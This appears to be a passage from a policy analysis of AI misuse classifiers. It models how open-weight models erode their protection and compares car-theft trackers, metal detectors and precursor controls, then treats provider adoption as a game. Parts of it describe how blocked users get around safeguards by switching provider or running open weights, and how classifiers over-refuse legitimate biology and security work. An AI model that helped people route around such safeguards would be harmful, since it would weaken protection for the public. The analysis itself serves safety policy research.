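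Anthropic itself overestimated its coverage. It assessed the risk in February 2026, before it knew about the gap, and later revised its assessment. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of the company's report, notes that the rating for known chemical and biological weapons worsened retroactively, although it still did not rise above "low". An outsider relying on the company's public statements during those eleven months would have recorded full coverage. A more accurate count would require a list of every way to reach the model, including test accounts, contractors' tools and resellers, and a recent test of the classifier on each.

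### How long before an unguarded model catches up

Coverage can be complete on the day a dangerous capability first appears and fall sharply a few months later. Suppose the first model with that capability is hosted behind a good classifier. The classifier protects the public until somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same capability. After that, the classifier mainly affects people who can't find or run the open model, or don't bother to.

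SecureBio says closed models lead open-weight ones by about four months, and concludes that the strongest safeguards offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. The figure comes from Epoch AI, which found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. The average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025.

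Estimates for particular skills are mostly longer. In tests of cyberattack skills published in July 2026, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. With longer exercises on simulated networks included, AISI's estimates of the lag ranged from four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's own estimates, the latest from October.

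| Published | What the tests measured | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4–7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

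The tests differ too much for the table to show a trend, and none of them measures the ability to help with a biological weapon. Public tests may also overstate how well open-weight models perform. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a four-month gap might be closer to eight. But this comparison may overstate the gap, because people who run private tests often access open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

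Doubling the lag from four months to eight can triple the number of attempts prevented, because it delays more people and delays them for longer. Suppose that ten people a month begin looking for help with an attack, that every hosted provider refuses them all, and that a fifth of those still waiting give up each month. With a four-month lag, 40 people start looking before the open-weight model appears. They face an average wait of two months, and about 14 give up. With an eight-month lag, 80 people start looking, they face an average wait of four months, and about 43 give up.

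Anyone who starts looking after the open-weight release doesn't have to wait. Over the first year, full adoption by hosted providers would therefore prevent 11% of the 120 attempts with a four-month lag and 36% with an eight-month lag. Both figures are much lower than the 95% that a good classifier might score in a test, even though the classifier works equally well all year.

The calculation assumes that models become dangerous at a single threshold of capability. If danger instead grows with every improvement in capability, the safeguards continue to protect against new risks. By the time an open-weight model matches January's best closed model, newer closed models have abilities that no open model has yet, and their classifiers guard those abilities. Attackers therefore stay about four months behind the best available help. This delay helps a lot if the newest models are much more dangerous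 than their predecessors, but very little if last winter's models could already give attackers the help they needed.

An open-weight release also doesn't let everyone run the model at home immediately. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Moonshot published the weights of its very large model Kimi K3 in July 2026 but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. Few amateurs have that hardware at home. They can rent it or use a company that hosts the model, but a hosting company could install a classifier. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year or less. Amateurs may therefore have to wait several months after the weights of the first comparable model appear before they can run a private copy on a home computer, where nobody can monitor its use.

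Once an open route exists, using it can be cheap. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* cites AISI's estimates, based on advertised prices, that one long run of a simulated cyberattack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These models aren't equally good, and a real attack has many other costs. But in the model where an attacker weighs the prize against the cost of a try, C, a fall of this size in C would make the coverage needed to deter most attackers unattainable.

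### Whom the delay affects

A few months' delay is valuable only if it holds back adversaries rather than defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats this as a race between sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and defenders scattered across many organisations, such as the people who maintain widely used software. A developer has shut both groups out of a new model, so they look for a substitute, which might be a rival's model, stolen weights or access bought through a middleman.

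The model assumes that each group finds substitutes at a constant rate, λ per year. The share of the group that has one after t years is then

1 − exp(−λt)

and the average wait is 1/λ years. The paper's illustrative rates are 0.95 for the adversaries and 0.70 for the defenders, which make the average waits 1.05 and 1.43 years.

| Time since the restriction began | Adversaries with a substitute | Defenders with a substitute | Difference (percentage points) |
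|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 16% | 5 |
| 6 months | 38% | 30% | 8 |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% | 11 |
| 2 years | 85% | 75% | 10 |
| 3 years | 94% | 88% | 6 |

After a year, 61% of the adversaries have a substitute but only 50% of the defenders do. If the developer had released the model to everyone at the start, the remaining 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have had access too. If the model is equally useful to both groups, the restriction has hurt the defenders more than the adversaries.

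This core part of the case that delay burdens defenders depends on who finds substitutes faster. In the paper's counterexample, adversaries find them at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, so a release would newly equip 82% of the adversaries and 22% of the defenders. Unequal usefulness can also reverse the conclusion. A model that helps an attacker five times as much as a defender may be worth withholding even if attackers find substitutes sooner. Nobody has measured either rate, and the paper describes its values as illustrative.

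The model's constant rates also fit open-weight releases badly, because it assumes that each actor finds a substitute independently. When a developer publishes weights, both groups gain access on the same day. Suppose that the illustrative rates describe only the other routes, such as theft, and that a comparable open-weight model appears after four months. By then, 27% of adversaries and 21% of defenders already have a substitute, and the release closes the gap for everyone able to use it. The adversaries' advantage never exceeds about six percentage points. A short lag therefore limits both the protection and the burden on defenders, because the release gives both groups access.

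The case for delay begins with opportunistic attackers, whom the comparison leaves out. The paper describes them as having few resources and no good way of getting a substitute until one is public. If their rate is close to zero, a release gives nearly all of them something they would otherwise have lacked. Misuse classifiers are aimed largely at such people. A state weapons programme has its own scientists, so a chatbot's refusal hinders it little, but a novice with a grievance may have no other source of help during those four months.

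Delay also gives defenders time to prepare. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves them less of it. To count as a head start, a defence has to be in place before adversaries find a substitute and before a comparable model becomes public. If defenders with early access complete their defences at a rate μ per year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ, and the public release comes after τ years, the chance of this is

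μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

The paper applies the formula to a developer that gives chosen defenders early access and later publishes the model itself. The formula works equally well if a competitor's open-weight release ends the early-access window. The table uses the paper's rate of 0.95 for the adversaries.

| Average time to put a defence in place | Release after 4 months | Release after 7 months | Release after 1 year |
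|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months (the paper's value) | 50% | 63% | 70% |
| 2 years | 13% | 20% | 26% |

A fast defender has an even chance of finishing within a four-month window, and a slow one will usually fail. Delay is therefore more useful in cybersecurity, where a defence may be a patch that takes days to write, although the patch still has to reach users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Vaccines, treatments and stockpiles take much longer than patches, so for biological threats a four-month delay mainly prevents attempts during those months. It contributes little to lasting defences unless they were already well advanced.

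Publishing weights too early is also harder to reverse than being too strict, because a developer can't recall published weights, while a provider can loosen its classifier the next day. The paper includes this irreversibility as a one-time loss from release.

It then compares four policies by their total benefits minus their harms, with later years counting for less. The policies are hosting the model without publishing it, giving selected defenders early access before publishing it, publishing it at once with safeguards that users can remove, and publishing it with minimal safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publication with removable safeguards came out best in 43.6%, early access for defenders in 31.3%, hosting only in 18.3% and publication with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. These are shares of the combinations tried, not probabilities that a policy is right. Widening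 the ranges of the assumptions raised the share for hosting only to 32.3%, and narrowing them lowered it to 7.7%.

The most relevant result for misuse classifiers is that hosting was best in 2.5% of combinations when the assumed harm from opportunistic attackers was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest quarter. The argument that restriction mostly hurts defenders is therefore weakest where many unsophisticated people could do serious damage, the situation biological classifiers are meant for.

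A classifier is also a milder restriction than withholding a model. Defenders can use the model for everything except requests that resemble an attack, so the classifier mainly hinders those whose work requires such requests. This group is large in cybersecurity, because investigating an intrusion means handling the attacker's code. After hosted models refused to help it analyse the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face recommended that providers keep their safeguards and that organisations have a vetted model of their own ready for such emergencies.

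In biology the overlap is smaller, since most models answer nearly all harmless questions. The researchers who lose most need answers from the second set, which covers work with both legitimate and dangerous uses. Marshall and colleagues propose giving verified scientists access to that material, supervised by their institutions, while refusing the most dangerous set to nearly everyone. This would spare many defenders the delay, but it would also create another route to a capable model. They warn that users may share their credentials, and that verifying someone's identity doesn't reveal their intent. Anthropic's contractors had also passed a check, which for eleven months was weaker than the classifier it replaced.

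## Checking the prediction against car theft, hijacking and drug precursors

The protection curves depend on what attackers do after a safeguard stops them, which so far has been an assumption. Economists and criminologists have studied this behavior in other settings, where a safeguard covered only some cars, some kinds of attack or some suppliers. These cases are not much like AI misuse, but they provide measurements of quantities that were only guesses in the formulas, most importantly the share of blocked harm that reappears elsewhere.

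### Hidden trackers in American cars

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. It went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached twelve American markets by the end of 1994. Police recovered 95% of the stolen cars that had it, compared with roughly 60% of all stolen cars, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

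LoJack doesn't prevent the car it's installed in from being stolen, and no sticker warns the thief. Thieves are therefore as likely to take a car with LoJack as one without it, and any fall in theft benefits every owner. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt found that car theft fell sharply in central cities after LoJack arrived, and more modestly in the rest of the state. Thefts dropped by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles. Yet five years after LoJack entered a market, only about 2% of the cars there had it, according to *Lojack*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture slides on the study, which covered 57 large cities from 1981 to 1994.

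If protection rose in proportion to coverage, 2% coverage could prevent at most 2% of thefts. The falls in individual cities probably overstate LoJack's effect, because car theft was also changing for other reasons. A better guide is Ayres and Levitt's estimate that every three LoJacks in a central city prevented one theft a year. The average LoJack city in the study had 1.4 million people and about 25,000 car thefts a year. If it had one car for every two people, 2% coverage would mean 14,000 LoJacks and about 4,700 fewer thefts a year, a fall of nearly a fifth and about nine times the most that proportional protection could produce.

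So few devices could do so much because professional thieves steal many cars. If a share c of cars has a tracker and a thief takes n cars without being able to tell them apart, the chance of taking at least one with a tracker is

1 − (1 − c)^n

If 3% of cars have a LoJack, the chance of stealing at least one equipped car is 3% for a thief who steals one car, 26% for ten cars, 78% for fifty and 95% for a hundred. Not every such theft ends in an arrest, but police made arrests three times as often when the stolen car had a LoJack. In Los Angeles, they also used the device to find 53 "chop shops", where thieves' customers break cars up for parts. *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime* (Cook and MacDonald, 2011) attributes the fall in theft mainly to the arrests.

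The formula is almost the reverse of (cE)^k, which applies to an attacker who tries several times to get help from an AI model. Each extra try helps that attacker, because one success is enough, whereas each extra theft puts the car thief in more danger, because one failure may end in prison. The right formula for a misuse classifier depends on what happens after it blocks a request. If nothing happens, the attacker loses little by trying again. If some providers quietly identified the people behind dangerous requests and passed serious cases to the police, a gang that sent thousands of requests to many providers would run a large risk of being caught, even if few providers took part.

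However, a car thief takes a new risk with each car, while a person seeking help from AI can stay with the first provider that answers. If that provider reports nobody, later requests carry no risk of being reported, and neither does using a private copy of an open-weight model. LoJack is the best evidence that protecting a small share of targets can help protect the rest, but its trackers were hidden, scattered among the cars, and could lead to arrest. A classifier that only refuses requests is revealed by its first refusal and carries no threat of punishment.

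Ayres and Levitt estimated that people who bought a LoJack received less than 10% of its total benefit. As a result, far fewer people bought one than would have been best for the public. In high-crime areas, an additional device was worth as much as 15 times its cost.

### The same tracker, advertised

In Mexico, thieves could tell which cars had the tracker. Ford had an exclusive agreement to install LoJack free in certain new models sold in four states, which included Mexico City and Guadalajara, and its dealers advertised this in the local media. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' reports of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004, which recorded the car's model, model year and state. If thieves move, theft in the uncovered states changes too, so comparing those states with covered ones would be misleading. Gonzalez-Navarro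 therefore compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for trends in each state.

| Cars | Thefts a year before the scheme | Estimated change | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford models with LoJack, covered states | 247 | −119 (−48%) | ±4 |
| The same models without it, other states | 42 | +22 (+52%) | ±10 |
| Other models, covered states | 3,873 | −298 (−8%) | ±460 |
| Other models, other states | 824 | +42 (+5%) | ±96 |

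The 22 thefts displaced to uncovered states amount to 18% of the 119 that the tracker prevented, so each prevented theft reduced total thefts by about 0.82. Thefts of the Ford models rose by 156% in the third of uncovered states closest to the scheme, within about 320 km. Farther away, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes this pattern to demand for stolen parts from particular models, which led thieves to steal the same models across the state line.

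Before the scheme, thieves stole 289 vehicles of the participating models a year, 85% of them in the four covered states. Deterring 48% of the thefts in those states would have cut the national total by 41% if no thefts had moved elsewhere. The actual cut was 97 thefts, or 34%. In the formula (cE)^k, that corresponds to about 1.2 tries, so the thieves behaved almost like attackers who give up after one refusal. The curve for attackers who know which targets are unguarded fits much worse. It predicts no benefit below full coverage, but thefts fell by a third even though these thieves knew which vehicles were unguarded.

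The 18% is less certain than its narrow margin of error suggests. The last row of the table is compatible with up to 138 extra thefts of other models in other states, which would more than cancel the 119 prevented. Other models were so numerous that a shift of that size would be hard to detect. An earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), concluded from the same scheme that most of the averted thefts had moved to neighbouring states. Because the same researcher's two analyses disagree this much, the safest reading is that some thefts were displaced, but probably not all.

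After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the tracking service, and only 60% did. Thieves couldn't see who had paid, so within the marked models the tracker had become a hidden safeguard again. It still deterred nearly as much theft, 44% in the second year against 51% in the first. Perhaps thieves didn't know that the service could lapse, or perhaps raising coverage from 60% to 100% adds little once attackers can't tell who is protected. The second explanation agrees with the American result.

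Ford cancelled the scheme in 2006 to cut costs. It had hoped to sell more cars, and its market share had not risen.

### Locks on some cars and locks on all of them

Car locks work more like misuse classifiers than trackers do, because they stop the attempt and don't lead to arrests. Cook and MacDonald describe how two countries introduced steering-column locks. From 1961, West Germany required the locks on every car, including old ones, which had to be refitted, and theft dropped sharply. American manufacturers began fitting them in 1969 under a federal rule that covered only new cars. Any effect there was so gradual that nobody has been able to separate it from other trends.

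A later American rule required manufacturers to mark the main parts of high-theft models with an identification number, so that stolen parts would be harder to sell. Theft shifted from marked cars to older, unmarked ones, by as much as 20% while the marked cars were new. As with the Fords, thieves could tell which cars to avoid, in this case by their age.

Once nearly all cars have a good lock, thieves have fewer easy targets to switch to. Fewer than 5% of new American cars had an engine immobiliser in 1989, and 86% did twenty years later. Farrell, of the University of Leeds, credits the spread of immobilisers with three decades of falling car theft. Cook and MacDonald add that better locks affect joyriders most. Between 1994 and 2006, juveniles fell from 44% to 25% of people arrested for car theft, a bigger drop than for other theft.

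This is encouraging, because biological-misuse classifiers are also meant mainly to stop people without much skill. But joyriders ran out of easy cars partly because old cars end up as scrap, whereas an old open-weight model stays as useful as when it was released.

### Metal detectors and the choice of attack

Most car thieves want money or a ride, so their behavior may be a poor guide to how people who want to kill would act. Hijackers are a closer match. Hijackings became much rarer after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, but it is harder to say whether terrorism also declined.

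In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler analysed quarterly counts of different types of transnational terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model, a vector autoregression, predicts the number of attacks of each type from the earlier numbers of all the types. This let them test whether the numbers shifted when a new policy began, while allowing for the way one type of attack tends to rise or fall with another. After the detectors came in, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers barricaded themselves in with hostages all rose.

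Enders says in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that terrorist groups have limited resources and try to economise on them as a business would. When one kind of attack takes more resources, they turn to similar kinds. They don't need to care about profit to do this.

The detectors succeeded in reducing hijackings, but they achieved less against hostage-taking and assassination as a whole. How much less depends on the harm each attack does as well as the number of attacks. Suppose detectors prevent ten hijackings with 100 hostages each but cause ten kidnappings of one person each. The number of attacks stays the same, but the number of hostages falls from 1,000 to 10. If the replacement attacks were assassinations instead, and the hijackers would have released their passengers, the detectors could increase the total harm.

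The evidence for this well-known case is also thin. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review of counter-terrorism research, agrees that metal detectors reduce hijackings and may push terrorists towards other attacks, but reports that the review found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure. When a policy begins in a single year, its effects are hard to separate from those of other changes at the time.

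Someone whom a chatbot refuses can change provider or change method, such as by going to a library or choosing a different weapon. The metal detector evidence is about changing method, which some groups did even though it takes new plans, new equipment and sometimes new people. Changing provider is much easier, so it should be at least as common among equally determined people. If every capable provider had a good classifier, changing method would be the only option left, and the hijacking record would then be the more useful guide. That record suggests that a complete safeguard on one route would still move some attacks to others, and the gain would depend on how much worse the alternatives are for the attacker.

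### Cutting off the ingredients of methamphetamine

In mid-1995, the US government disrupted the supply of legally manufactured chemicals that illegal laboratories were turning into methamphetamine. The US Department of Justice reports that drug enforcement agents seized over 25 metric tons from three companies between May and December. The case resembles a safeguard on a few major AI providers, because making these chemicals requires a large industrial plant and production is concentrated.

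In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured what happened to the drug and its users. They examined Californian data, according to The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its old level within 18 months |
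| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

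The effect was large but faded as the market recovered. If the fall in hospital admissions shrank steadily from 50% to nothing over 18 months, the operation prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. An official looking only at the first month might have expected admissions to stay halved. Judging by price alone, the same official would have concluded by the fourth month that the effect had ended, when purity and harm to users may still have been well below normal.

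The result fits the case of a safeguard that covers nearly every capable source on its first day and loses coverage as substitutes appear. The timescale is also similar, since on most estimates open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind closed ones. But drug laboratories use up their ingredients, so seizures hurt them, while downloaded weights can be reused indefinitely. A drug shortage also permanently prevents the harm from any drug use that would have happened during it. Someone who needs help with a single attack can wait, so a temporary shortage of help prevents only attacks by people who lose interest or are caught in the meantime.

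A smaller and more typical intervention did worse. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted the sale of cold medicines that contain the same ingredients, with purchase limits, identity checks and locked cabinets. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared each state before and after its law with states whose laws took effect at other times. The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, but domestic production fell by only about 25% because most of the closed laboratories were small. The quality-adjusted price did not rise, and the share of people who tested positive at work or in hospital did not detectably change. Users apparently got methamphetamine made elsewhere, and imports from Mexico rose at around the same time.

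Having fewer laboratories was a benefit in itself, because they are dangerous and leave toxic waste. For drug use, though, the laws fit the most pessimistic protection curve, in which closing some sources achieves nothing while another good source stays open. Earlier federal controls had the same problem. A 1988 law regulated the ingredients as bulk powder but not in processed form, and later laws tightened the rules on tablets but exempted blister packs. Dobkin and colleagues report that producers switched each time to whatever the law had left out.

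Controls can also change who supplies the market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* examines the Czech Republic, where production had been small in scale, and warns that regulating the ingredients may bring in organised and international groups. The AI equivalent may be criminals who sell ways around a chatbot's limits.

### Why most blocked crime does not reappear

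Despite the example of the cold-medicine laws, research on crime prevention as a whole suggests that blocked harm does not always come back somewhere else. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, measures such as locks, guards and cameras that make a particular crime harder to commit in a particular place. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved. According to Cook and MacDonald's summary of the review, displacement was about as likely as its opposite, in which places without the measure also became safer. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the reduction at the protected place. Cook and MacDonald also cite a surge of police in London after terrorist attacks, which reduced crime in the boroughs where it took place, with no sign of displacement.

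There are two reasons to expect displacement to be partial. Some offenders act only when they see an easy chance, and don't go looking for another. Owners also tend to guard the most valuable targets best, so the remaining targets are less rewarding. In Cook and MacDonald's example, jewellers keep the real jewels in glass cases wired to alarms and leave the costume jewellery on open racks. A thief who takes the costume jewellery instead has been displaced but does much less damage. Guarding the most capable AI models first would similarly leave attackers with less useful help.

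The review's 574 observations are weaker evidence than 574 independent tests would be, because several often came from the same evaluation. Evaluations can also detect displacement only where they measure crime. If the Mexican study had covered only the four states with trackers, it would have found theft of other models level or slightly down and reported no displacement, because the thieves had moved to neighboring states.

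An average over many crimes is not a forecast for a new one, because what an attacker must do to get around the safeguard varies greatly between cases.

| Safeguard | What it took to get around it | What happened to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden LoJack, United States | Thieves had no way to tell which cars to avoid | Thefts of unequipped cars fell too |
| Advertised LoJack, Mexico | Stealing the same model in another state | About 18% of it moved, on the best estimate |
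| Metal detectors | Organising a different kind of attack | Some of it moved, in unknown proportion |
| State limits on cold medicines | Supplying the drug from elsewhere | Drug use did not detectably fall |
| Misuse classifier at some providers | Sending the same request to another provider | Depends on how many people try again |

### Changing chatbot is easier than changing crime

A Mexican car thief who wanted a Ford without a tracker had to travel, and a hijacker who turned to kidnapping had to learn a different trade. Someone refused by one AI provider can paste the same words into another provider's website a minute later, without an accomplice and usually without any risk of arrest. Distance seems to have limited displacement in Mexico, but there is no distance between websites. If all the uncovered Fords there had been as close as those in the nearest states, and theft of them had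 risen by the same 156%, there would have been about 66 extra thefts a year instead of 22, and displacement would have been 55% instead of 18%. The calculation is crude, since the 156% is itself an uncertain estimate, but it shows how much of the low displacement in Mexico may be due to geography.

Some obstacles to switching models remain. A novice who turns to a less familiar model may be unable to tell good instructions from bad ones stated confidently. The strongest open-weight models are hard to run at home. Someone who asked on impulse may take a refusal as a sign of being watched, and stop. These obstacles are largest for unskilled people, so some of them may not switch.

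Direct evidence on what refused users do is much weaker than the evidence on car thieves. Hugging Face's security team switched to an open-weight model after the July 2026 break-in, but one skilled team with a legitimate need is not enough to estimate how often refused users switch. BioTIER's model-shopping results measure what a person could gain by switching, but they don't measure how many people do it.

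A single provider can't tell whether a blocked user gave up or switched to a rival's chatbot, because the requests stop in both cases. Several providers together could learn more, with a design much like the Mexican one. When one of them tightens its filter on a known date, the others could count the people who send them similar dangerous requests before and after. Google probably created such an opportunity when it added a filter to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Suppose that a new filter turned away 1,000 people a month, and that 300 more people than usual then made similar requests to other providers. At least 30% of those turned away would have tried again elsewhere. The true share could be higher, because providers can't count requests made to private copies of open-weight models. A small rise would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation, and the count would include failed attempts.

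The number of tries people make greatly affects how much misuse a partly adopted classifier prevents. With 90% coverage and a 95% block rate, the formula (cE)^k implies that 83% of attempts are prevented if people give up as easily as the Mexican thieves, at 1.2 tries each. This falls to 63% at three tries and 21% at ten. The first figure may be about right for people who ask on a whim, but somebody who has spent months planning an attack is unlikely to give up that quickly.

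## Predicting which providers will adopt

A coverage figure such as 90% results from decisions by companies that watch one another. Adoption isn't random, because each company has its own costs and its own reasons to go first, wait or refuse. People deciding whether to get vaccinated also react to what others do, and a simple model of their behaviour shows why voluntary campaigns tend to stall.

### Why voluntary vaccination stops short

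Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the Theory of Games*, asked how many people would accept a vaccine if everyone considered only their own risk. Let ρ be the harm a person expects from the vaccine, as a fraction of the harm expected from the disease. In their model the disease circulates all the time and the vaccine is perfect. An unvaccinated person's chance of catching the disease sooner or later is then

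1 − 1/(R0(1 − c))

which falls as coverage rises and reaches zero at the critical coverage. A self-interested person accepts the vaccine as long as this chance is greater than ρ, so coverage stops rising when the two are equal:

c = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − ρ))

For any ρ above zero, this is lower than the critical coverage of 1 − 1/R0. Near that level, an unvaccinated person is hardly ever exposed to the disease, so even a tiny risk from the vaccine is reason enough to decline it.

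| Expected harm of vaccine relative to disease (ρ) | Voluntary coverage, R0 = 3 | Voluntary coverage, R0 = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the critical coverage) | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 0.10 | 63.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 91.1% |
| 0.50 | 33.3% | 86.7% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 73.3% |

For a disease as contagious as measles, the shortfall is small unless people badly overestimate the vaccine's risk. Bauch and Earn also found that coverage is hard to restore after a vaccine scare, even once fear of the vaccine has largely passed. Their model leaves out school requirements and people who get vaccinated to protect others, both of which raise coverage.

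When coverage of a voluntary vaccine drops, the disease returns and more people want the vaccine, which raises coverage again. AI providers have no such automatic correction. As providers adopt a safeguard, the attackers they block move to a provider that hasn't, but that provider gains a stronger reason to adopt only if it bears some of the harm its users do.

### A safeguard that pays only if all four adopt

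Suppose four providers are deciding whether to install a biological-misuse classifier. Each loses 2 units by adopting it. If all four adopt, each gains 5, because an attack would have hurt its staff, customers and industry. If even one doesn't, attackers use that provider and nobody gains anything.

When every provider adopts, each gets a benefit of 5 minus a cost of 2, which leaves it with 3. A provider that dropped out would save the cost but lose the benefit and end up with 0, so it stays. When no provider adopts, each has 0, and a provider that adopted alone would end up with −2, so none does. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and which one occurs depends on what the providers expect of each other.

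Let j be the probability that one provider assigns to the other three all adopting. Adopting is worth 5j − 2 to it on average, which is positive only if j is above 40%. If the provider thinks its rivals decide independently, it must be about 74% confident that each one will adopt, since 0.74³ is about 0.4. As the number of providers grows, the confidence it needs in each rival approaches 100%.

| Number of providers | Confidence needed in each rival |
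|---|---|
| 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |

There is a threshold here too, but it applies to what providers expect of each other. Four providers that would all like the safeguard leave it uninstalled until their confidence that each rival will install it rises above 74%, at which point they all install it.

Providers' expectations about one another also make an average forecast of coverage misleading. Suppose an analyst expects 75% of the four providers to adopt. If each decides independently with a 75% chance of adopting, all four adopt only 32% of the time. If they all follow one another, all four adopt 75% of the time and none adopt the other 25%. Expected coverage is the same in both cases, but the second is more than twice as likely to protect the public against an attacker who knows which provider is unguarded.

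### Customers whom adopters turn away

A classifier refuses some legitimate requests, and the customers who made them may go to a provider without one. Let d be what a provider gains from these customers if it is the only one without a classifier.

| | Other three all adopt | At least one other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 3 | −2 |
| Don't adopt | d | 0 |

A provider now adopts only if 5j − 2 is greater than dj, or

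j > 2/(5 − d)

The required chance that the others all join rises from 40% with no such gain to 50% when d is 1, 67% when d is 2 and 100% when d is 3. Above 3, the providers face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better without the classifier whatever the others do, although all four would prefer universal adoption (3 each) to none (0 each). Better information about rivals' intentions can lead a group with no adopters to adopt while d is small, but not once d exceeds 3, because even a provider certain that the others would adopt would decline and take the customers.

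The size of d depends heavily on the classifier's false alarms. A laboratory that met as many refusals as Llama Guard 4 produced in LatchBio's test would look for another provider, and would probably move its other work there too. If d is 4 and falls in proportion to false alarms, halving them reduces d to 2 and turns the dilemma back into a problem of trust. Improving the classifier's accuracy can therefore raise adoption as well as spare biologists needless refusals.

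### Group size and tipping

Laboratory experiments suggest how groups behave when everyone depends on the least cooperative member. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports an experiment in which each player chose a number from 1 to 7. Each player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Players earned $1.30 each if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents each if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

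In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest choice soon fell to 1 and stayed there, even though the players had an obvious shared interest in 7. Most pairs who played together repeatedly reached 7. When the experimenters removed the cost of choosing a high number, large groups also mostly chose 7, but their choices fell again once the cost returned. Providers that adopt a safeguard while a subsidy makes it free may therefore drop it when the subsidy ends.

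BioTIER tested models from ten developers, so the AI market is larger than a pair and somewhat smaller than the groups that failed. The players also had less information than companies do, because they couldn't talk and learned only the lowest number after each round. AI companies can publish test results, invite auditors and, within the limits of antitrust law, discuss their plans. Each of these could raise a provider's confidence in its rivals above the required level, but only if the information is believable.

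*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies companies whose protection partly depends on others, such as airlines that accept transferred baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in and still load a bomb from a partner that doesn't screen. Suppose, using invented figures, that an airline without screening has a 20% chance of checking in a bomb, that a partner without screening has a 10% chance of passing one on, and that an explosion costs 1,000. If the partner screens its bags, the airline's own screening saves 200 on average. If the partner doesn't, there is a 10% chance of an explosion anyway, so the airline's screening saves only 180. If screening costs 190, the airline should screen if and only if its partner does. With five partners that don't screen, the saving falls to 118.

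A company surrounded by careless rivals therefore has less reason to be careful itself. Kunreuther and Heal also showed that when companies differ, one or a few of them may be able to tip the rest into investing, because each company that invests makes investing more worthwhile for the next.

AI providers could tip in a similar way if holdouts attract blame. This example again sets the cost of adoption at 2 but leaves out the shared benefit of 5. Each provider gets some private gain from adopting, plus 0.6 for every rival that has already adopted, because a court or a customer will ask a holdout why it lacks a safeguard that others have.

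| Provider | Private gain if it adopts first | Rivals that have adopted | Total gain from adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | 2.1 |
| C | 1.0 | 2 | 2.2 |
| D | 0.4 | 3 | 2.2 |

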